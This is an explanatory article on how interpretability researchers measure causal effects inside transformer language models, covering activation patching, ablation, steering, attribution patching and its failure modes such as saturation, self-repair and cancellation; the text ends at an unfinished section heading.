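# Activation interventions and gradient-based sensitivity: how causal effects inside neural networks are measured

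## Activations, interventions and derivatives

Activation interventions and gradient-based sensitivity analysis are two ways of finding out which internal states of a neural network cause its output. With an intervention, a researcher changes one of those states while the network runs and records the output. With a gradient, the researcher leaves the run unchanged and uses calculus to work out how a small change to a state would have affected the output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its parts. Researchers can see and overwrite every number inside the network, but it is hard to learn which numbers matter and for what.

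### What a transformer computes

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a reasonably good one puts much of that probability on "Paris".

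A transformer language model first uses a table to look up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, as described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

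Each layer then adds two things to the stream. The first comes from a set of attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only heads carry information from one token to another. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "in", so some head or chain of heads has to bring information about the Eiffel Tower to that position.

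The second addition comes from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's own length. The numbers just after the non-linear function are the neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step that most models apply before each block, one layer comes to this:

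x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

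An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one place for one input. It could be the residual stream at the word "Tower" in layer 10, the output of one attention head or, in the smallest case, the value of a single neuron. Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. The methods below do not change the weights.

### Replacing a state

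For a single activation, such as the residual stream at the token "Tower" halfway through the model, we can ask how the score for "Paris" changes if we replace the vector with a different one. We can also ask how fast the score changes if we nudge the vector slightly.

Researchers answer the first question with an activation intervention. They replace or modify the activation during a run and let the rest of the network compute from the new value, while earlier computations stay the same.

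Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output, which should favour "Rome". A third run uses the corrupted prompt again but sets one activation to its saved clean value. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation carried something that matters for the answer. Researchers can also patch corrupted values into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results.

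An activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" reflects many facts at once: that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, which landmark, and that a place name should follow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching isolates the facts that differ between two prompts, so the results depend on the choice of second prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the language of the prompt.

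The researcher also needs an output score, a single number to compare across runs. The probability of "Paris" would do, but many people prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Because the softmax total cancels, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The subtraction also removes the effect of parts of the model that raise both logits equally. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the example of a sentence where the model must choose between the names John and Mary, and parts that favour names in general raise the logits of both.

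Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run. The patch then restores (1 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 4/7, or about 57%, of the gap.

The standard shorthand for all this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose do-notation writes "the score on input x when someone sets activation h to the value h′" as S(x | do(h ← h′)). The measured effect of an intervention is then

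S(x | do(h ← h′)) − S(x).

The "do" means that the researcher sets h to h′ while keeping the input x fixed, which changes only h and whatever depends on it. If the researcher instead looked at the scores on inputs where h happens to equal h′, those inputs would also differ from x in many other ways.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate patching with a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. While running it on a recording of rain, they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with the output they had saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. Patching only the second block, or only the third, also flipped it, so a flip alone does not identify a single block that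 determines the classification. The example uses only one pair of recordings.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros; mean ablation uses its average over a dataset; resample ablation uses its value on another input, which makes it a form of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda find the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zeroing or averaging is also less specific than patching between matched prompts. If an activation reflected both the language and the landmark, zeroing it may make the output worse because either one was lost, and the experimenter cannot tell which.

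Steering adds a vector to an activation rather than replacing the activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the altered state as h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the chosen vector and α sets the strength. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to compute v is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one mean from the other. A pair of single words can be enough, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used "love" and "hate" as one such pair. In those experiments, steering at later layers had stronger effects, but adding the vector to the last residual stream reliably broke the model's syntax, perhaps because no attention layers remained to integrate the change.

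### Nudging a state

The slope of a function at a point measures how fast the output would change as the input moves from that point. For y = x² at x = 3, y is 9 and the slope is 6, so increasing x by 0.01 should raise y by about 0.06. The actual increase is 0.0601. If x increases by 2, the slope gives an estimate of 12, but y actually rises by 16, from 9 to 25. The slope at one point can therefore give a poor estimate of the change over a large step.

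A function with several inputs has one slope for each input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a partial derivative as the change in output per unit of a vanishingly small change in one input, with the others held constant. The vector of all the partial derivatives is the gradient. Suppose the gradient of a score with respect to a two-number activation is (0.5, −2), and an intervention would change the activation by (0.2, 0.1). Multiplying pairwise and adding gives 0.5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.1, which is the first-order estimate of the intervention's effect on the score. The calculation for a language model is the same but has more terms. The inputs are the coordinates of an activation, and the function is everything the network does between that activation and the output score.

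The Jacobian is what the gradient becomes when there are several outputs too. It is a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, and *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) builds it by stacking the outputs' gradients on top of one another. Take two outputs, y₁ = x₁ × x₂ and y₂ = 4x₁ − x₂, at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1:

| | response to x₁ | response to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
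| y₁ | 1 | 2 |
| y₂ | 4 | −1 |

If x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1, the matrix gives a change of 1 × 0.1 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.1 in y₁ and 4 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.5 in y₂. Recomputing the functions gives changes of −0.11 and 0.5. The matrix is exact for y₂ because y₂ is linear, but slightly off for y₁ because y₁ multiplies its two inputs together, an operation that is common in transformers.

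In a transformer, a natural choice is the Jacobian from the residual stream at a middle layer to the residual stream at the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, whose residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide, this matrix has 2.56 million entries for every pair of token positions. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix expresses the sensitivities in terms of logits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages such Jacobians over a thousand prompts, then uses this multiplication to turn an activation into a readable list of words.

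### Why researchers use both

An intervention gives more direct evidence than a derivative, because the altered state passes through the rest of the network. But testing every component this way is slow, because each intervention needs its own forward pass, the full computation from input to output. For Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component. Testing them all would take that many forward passes for a single prompt pair, and a reliable estimate averages over many pairs.

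A gradient takes far less computation because the backward pass, the procedure used to train neural networks, calculates it layer by layer from the single output score back towards the input. At each layer, it multiplies the derivative it already has by that layer's local derivatives. Once it has the gradient for layer 21, it needs only one more such step to get the gradient for layer 20. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation in the model.

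Nanda calculates how much compute attribution patching saves for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching makes a first-order estimate of the effects of all those patches with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

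Researchers usually use gradients to save compute, but gradients also cover more possible changes. A patch tests one replacement vector, and a second replacement needs a second run, whereas a single gradient estimates the effect of any small change to the activation. The usual practice is therefore to find candidates with gradients and test them with interventions. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect, then patch them, starting with the highest, to remove false positives. Nanda recommends using the estimate to generate hypotheses and more rigorous methods to confirm them.

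The value of a result of either kind depends partly on whether the prediction matches the measurement. The step from one prompt's activation to another's may be closer in size to the 2 than to the 0.01 in the slope example, so the derivative may predict the intervention's effect poorly.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions rest on the assumption that the altered state is normal for the model. Researchers often leave this assumption untested, they note, even though some experiments multiply internal feature values by as much as 15. A state the network never reaches by itself may trigger computations it never otherwise performs.

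A logit difference compares two candidate words at one position in a text, so it does not directly measure behaviour such as truthfulness or willingness to help with something dangerous. Finding out whether steering has changed that behaviour requires running the altered model and reading what it writes.

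## What an activation intervention measures

The measured effect of replacing an activation h with a value v is S(x | do(h ← v)) − S(x). It contains no approximation error because both scores come from running the network on the same input. The effect depends on v, the prompts, the score, and the direction of patching (whether the researcher damages a working run or repairs a damaged one), so the same component can have different measured effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes patching effects as relative to a chosen intervention and output metric.

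### The replacement value

A transformer has no "off" value for a component, so every ablation has to replace the component's activation with some other value. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. If every prompt is an English sentence, the mean activation still encodes that the text is English, whereas zero ablation removes that information too.

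The choice of replacement value can decide the result. One experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit, a set of components thought to carry out a particular computation, and replaced everything else. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. Zeroing preserves more predictions here because some components outside the circuit push against the predicted token. Zeroing removes that opposition, so the token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

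*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the component with the constant that hurts the model least, found by gradient descent. The paper argues that an arbitrary replacement removes information about the input and may also give later layers a misleading value, which it calls spoofing. Any constant removes all of the component's information about the input, so any extra loss from a worse constant must come from spoofing. However, the method measures something slightly different, namely how well the model could do without the component if later layers received the least harmful constant in its place.

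*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and a neuron whose activation differs between them. The neuron's value on the current prompt is +1, its value on the partner prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If the neuron's value is 6 on the current prompt, a true statement, and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero then puts it at −2 on the scale, so a researcher who does this to delete the signal instead reverses it and doubles its strength.

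### The prompts and the score

Much of the evidence on prompts and scores comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a circuit for this in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. At the end of the circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the last position.

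Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt in two ways. Changing the second "John" traces how the model works out which name repeats, and with this change patching missed most of the three name movers. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" to other names traces the names themselves, and almost every variant of the method then found all three. Researchers now sometimes choose between such corruptions deliberately. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of corrupted prompts that swaps the letter of the correct option and another that swaps its content.

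The size of a measured effect also depends on the score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this problem but can mislead in another way. In the earlier example, the difference was 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that breaks the model and leaves the two logits equal would bring the difference to 0, and so appear to restore 3/7, or 43%, of the gap. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this.

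Some influential experiments in 2022 and 2023 corrupted prompts by adding large random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a related token, as in the Colosseum example. They ran 145 pairs of factual prompts through GPT-2 XL and restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that factual recall happens there, but the peak almost vanished with token swaps. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the noise peak was two to five times higher than the token-swap peak.

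Zhang and Nanda's tests on 500 name prompts suggest why noise and token swaps can give different results. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token swaps kept this pattern and only switched the names' roles, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. They then restored the heads that control where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run) but only 0.49 after noise, apparently because noise had damaged other parts of the mechanism. They call this evidence tentative, and noise did not always exaggerate the peak. On arithmetic in the model GPT-J, token swaps gave a sharper peak than noise.

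They also found that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. The circuit has two such heads. The logit difference detected both, but probability missed one. After the token swap, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the missed head's score of −0.022 was too small to meet their detection threshold.

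Practice has largely followed their advice. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise corruption had seen little recent use. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for methods that find circuits, pairs each input with a matched counterfactual and scores the normalised logit difference, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They object that the logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit can score far above 1 at some sizes, which can hide poor scores at others. Zero ablation is still used, though. Li and Subramani (2026) use it as their main method in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

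### Noising, denoising and two logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for patching a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests what breaks the behaviour, and "denoising" for patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests what restores it. The two tests are not symmetric, as two tiny circuits show.

Suppose components A and B feed a component C, and only C affects the output directly. A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

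| | Noising: set A to 0 in the clean run | Denoising: set A to 1 in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

Corrupting either input of the AND gate destroys the output, while restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Corrupting only one input of the OR gate does nothing because the other still carries the signal, while restoring either one brings the output back. A researcher who only uses noising would therefore conclude that neither input of the OR gate matters, and one who only uses denoising would conclude the same about the AND gate.

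*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tell gates apart and adds a third type, the adder, where C = A + B. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to adders. In the circuits the paper examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, and AND gates joined routes with different functions. The paper also notes that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss part of every OR gate.

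Researchers often say that noising shows a component is "necessary" and denoising shows it is "sufficient". These terms are reasonable if their conditions are stated. "Necessary" means that replacing the component's activation with the chosen value lowers the score on these prompts when everything the component doesn't affect keeps its clean value. "Sufficient" means that restoring the activation brings the answer back when everything before and alongside it still comes from the corrupted prompt. Neither is a property of the component alone. For example, an input A is necessary in an AND gate and sufficient in an OR gate, although A itself behaves identically in both.

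Sufficiency is also easy to achieve near the end of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", since its saved value already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the last token recovers the answer on every task, so it doesn't show where the network computed the answer.

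Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raises the related problem that causal effects do not always carry through a chain. Suppose changing A moves a neuron from 5 to 3, but the score only changes if the neuron drops below zero. Then A affects the neuron, and the neuron can affect the score, but A does not affect the score. Combining effects that were measured one link at a time can therefore produce a causal chain that the model does not have.

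A component can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and compared the damage from zeroing a task's own circuit with the average damage from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the two differed by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. The circuits did matter, since zeroing a random set of components of the same size and make-up usually hurt less. But the circuits for every task contained mostly the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific.

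### Total, direct and indirect effects

The formula at the start of this discussion gives the total effect, because the change to h spreads through everything computed after it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate it from two other quantities. Let M stand for all the components after h:

- The direct effect sets h to v but holds M at its values from the unmodified run: S(x | do(h ← v, M ← M(x))) − S(x). The change can only reach the output along the residual stream.
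- The indirect effect leaves h alone and gives M the values it takes under the ablation. The change can only reach the output through later components.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7 from that logit. Zeroing the head has a direct effect of −1.0 and an indirect effect of +0.7, so the total effect is −0.3. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because the example is linear, but they generally don't in a real network, where the effect of one component can depend on the state of another.

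The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer. The final residual stream is the sum of what each component added, so multiplying one component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its contribution to each logit, provided the final rescaling step stays fixed. Only components at the last token position have a direct effect on the prediction of the next token. Components at earlier positions can affect it only through attention heads.

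Path patching extends this idea to any pair of components. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* asks how much a sender head affects a chosen receiver, such as another head's input, without passing through other heads. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value. Save what arrives at the receiver.
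4. Run the original prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the value saved in step 3, and record the score.

The feed-forward blocks can change in step 3, so a path through one still counts as direct. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers first measure the effects of paths from each head to the logits, then pick the heads with the largest effects and look for earlier heads that act on them.

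Path patching can separate structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal.

### Self-repair

Real models behave much like the example of the head and the neuron that partly cancels it. Ablating a component often does less damage than expected from its direct effect, because later components change their output, which partly compensates for the ablation. Researchers call this self-repair.

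McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes models to develop backups. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it.

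Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families also compensate for the ablation of single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

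Part of the repair came from the final normalization step, in which the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part came from small sets of neurons, different for different prompts, whose outputs had been counteracting the head's and weakened once it was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

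*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers one account of what the repairing components do before an intervention, treating them as dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, the logit difference between the right and wrong name is 2.57, and removing the three main name movers changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

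Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is often no dormant backup to switch on. They studied a true/false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They changed the core signal in steps from its normal value to its opposite and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed. Of these, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on at a threshold would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. The researchers call 52 of the 68 "counterweights": they already opposed the core in the unmodified model, and weakening the core reduced that opposition.

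The evidence for counterweights is good for this task, but the proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose the 81 for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' account could still be right, since in practice it is hard to tell a head that contributes almost nothing in the normal run from one that opposes slightly.

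A small measured effect does not show that a component is unimportant. Another component may be able to produce the same effect on its own, as in an OR gate. Later components may replace the contribution after the ablation, or they may have been cancelling it all along, in which case it had little net influence in the normal run either. The replacement value may resemble the original, or the prompts may not differ in anything the component handles. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and later components compensate too imperfectly to hide most of them. Components of borderline importance are easier to miss.

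### How far the "gold standard" goes

McGrath and colleagues note that earlier work proposed ablation as a gold standard for interpretability evidence. Similar language persists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching supports "definitive causal claims", and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies robot-control models, checks a gradient estimate against patching effects that it calls "ground-truth". The second use is fair, because an estimate of a patch's effect is correct if it matches the actual effect.

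A patch measures how much the score changes when h is set to v on a given input. The contribution of h in the normal run has to be inferred from this, and self-repair can make the inference wrong. Rushing and Nanda also note that ablation may put the model in a state that no input could produce, and that such a state can activate a hidden pathway that is inactive on normal states.

There is also the matter of combinations. Write Δ(A) for the effect of ablating A alone and Δ(A, B) for the effect of ablating both. Their interaction is

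I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

For the OR gate, each single ablation has an effect of 0 and the double ablation has an effect of −1, so the interaction is −1 and accounts for the entire joint effect. For the AND gate, the single and double ablations all have an effect of −1, so the interaction is +1. Three components have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The joint effect of ablating n components is the sum of their individual effects and the interactions for every subset of two or more.

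Arora and colleagues conclude that a complete causal account requires intervening on every subset of a network's n components, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ passes per prompt. Testing only single heads and pairs of heads would take about 10,400.

Patching in both directions helps with simple gates but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose C is 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting one input in the clean run leaves two at 1, and restoring one in the corrupted run sets only one to 1. C doesn't change in either case, so patching one input at a time misses all three.

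Interactions between components are large enough to matter in practice. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, depending on the window size. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models of gene activity, found that single-component effects did not add up to the total in 10 of 16 comparisons. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues more generally that scores from single patches need not predict the effect of patching the same components together, although most studies use those scores to choose groups of components.

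Measuring interactions with only one chosen group of components takes less computation. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of components, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, so there is no need to measure each interaction separately. With the three name movers removed, this ranking identified the eight backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.67. The approach depends on knowing which components to remove first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

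## What a gradient measures, and where it misses the measured effect

The derivation of attribution patching takes a few lines and makes plain what the estimate leaves out.

### The formula

Hold the input fixed and treat the score S as a function of one activation a. A patch moves the activation from a to a′, a step of δ = a′ − a. Taylor's theorem expands the score around the current state:

S(a + δ) = S(a) + ∇S(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

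∇S(a) is the gradient at the unpatched state. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. The dots stand for terms in the third and higher powers of the step. If we subtract S(a) from both sides, the left side becomes the measured effect of the patch. Keeping only the first term on the right gives attribution patching:

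measured effect ≈ ∇S(a) · (a′ − a).

Nanda proposed the method under this name. Kramár and colleagues point out that engineers had already used similar formulas to prune neural networks, by finding parts they could delete with little loss in performance.

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, which is the clean run when estimating noising and the corrupted run when estimating denoising. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over many prompt pairs, because the estimates for a component that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others could otherwise cancel.

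The formula multiplies coordinate by coordinate and sums the products, so its estimates for the parts of an activation always add up to its estimate for the whole. Measured effects need not add up, and the gap can be informative. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied the final state of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from one movie review to another. This moved the model's verdict exactly as far as swapping the review itself. They then copied only one direction of that state, found by a training procedure, and the verdict moved three times as far. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the verdict in the opposite direction by roughly twice the total effect. The training procedure rewarded a large effect, so it favoured directions whose effects are partly cancelled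 by the rest of the state. When they changed only the training target, from the largest possible effect to the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

### One patch, estimated from both ends

Suppose the activation is a single number a and the score is its sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest at a = 0, where its slope is 0.25, and almost flat at a = 6, where its slope is 0.0025.

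| Patch | Measured effect | Slope at the start × step | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 6 to 0 | −0.498 | 0.0025 × (−6) | −0.015 |
| a from 0 to 6 | +0.498 | 0.25 × 6 | +1.5 |

Both patches connect the same two states, so their measured effects are equal and opposite, but the estimates differ a hundredfold in size. Starting from 6, the estimate is 34 times too small. Starting from 0, it is three times too large, and impossible because a sigmoid can't rise by more than 1. The formula uses only the slope at the starting point. Taking the slope halfway, at a = 3, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do in their theory, gives 0.27 in either direction, only about half of the true change.

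Researchers can catch an overestimate by patching the component, which takes one more forward pass. But they usually patch only the components with the largest estimates, so they miss an important component if its estimate is tiny. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on these false negatives, which they trace to two causes.

### Saturated attention

In an attention head, the attending position supplies a query, each position it can attend to supplies a key, and the dot product of query and key is that position's attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If we change one key and hold the others fixed, the weight on that position is a sigmoid of its score. A head with 99.8% of its weight on one word is therefore like the example at a = 6. The gradient predicts almost no change, even though a patch might move the head's attention entirely to other positions.

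Other functions flatten out too. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so if the neuron is off in the unpatched run, its gradient and the estimate are both zero, even if the patch would switch it on strongly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a smooth curve where the true change is 0.993 but the slope at the endpoint is 0.034. Multiplying that slope by the size of the input would make the input look nearly irrelevant.

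To see whether saturation matters in a real model, Kramár and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country. They patched in activations from the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. The patched components were each head's queries, keys, values (the vectors that carry the information a head moves) and output, at every position. The researchers ranked these components by measured effect and by estimated effect. Many components with large measured effects had low estimated ranks, and these were mostly keys and queries. Many of them also changed the attention weights a great deal when patched, as we would expect from saturation.

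They fix this by computing the softmax instead of approximating it. For each key or query, they compute the attention weights the patched vector would produce, subtract the original weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. In the sigmoid example, if the score depends linearly on the attention weight, this gives the exact answer, −0.498. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes, and on the Barcelona prompt it removed most of the false negatives. The method still uses a linear estimate for everything after the softmax.

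The score can also be flat. The slope of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model already gives "Spain" 99.9%, that slope is 0.001, and almost every component that acts by raising or lowering the "Spain" logit will look unimportant. A logit difference has no such flat region. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the extreme case. Some researchers score a patch by its KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero in the unpatched run and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and attribution patching returns zero for every component.

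### Effects that cancel

Gradient estimates can also be far off when self-repair or counterweights cancel most of a head's effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 on the score, and later components oppose it with an indirect effect of −0.95, so the total effect is 0.05. A single backward pass adds up the contributions of all paths from the head to the score. If it estimates the direct path exactly but overstates the indirect path by 5%, at −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true effect. A 5% error would be minor if either path acted alone, but here it is almost as large as the total effect. If the pass understates the indirect path by 5% instead, the estimate is 0.0975, about twice the true effect.

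Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In an eleven-layer model where the whole indirect effect of our head passes through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, 1. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The sum is 1.0225, and dividing by 10 gives about 0.10. This is twice the true effect but forty times the old estimate, so a researcher working down the list is far more likely to reach the head.

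On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop sharply improved the ranks of the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A large ratio means that indirect effects are cancelling much of the direct effect. The ratios for two of the missed neurons were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation hiding it must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the amount of cancellation tends to vary between prompts.

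The paper calls the method with both repairs AtP*. It evaluates only how the method ranks components, and gives no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the measured ones.

### Curvature further down the network

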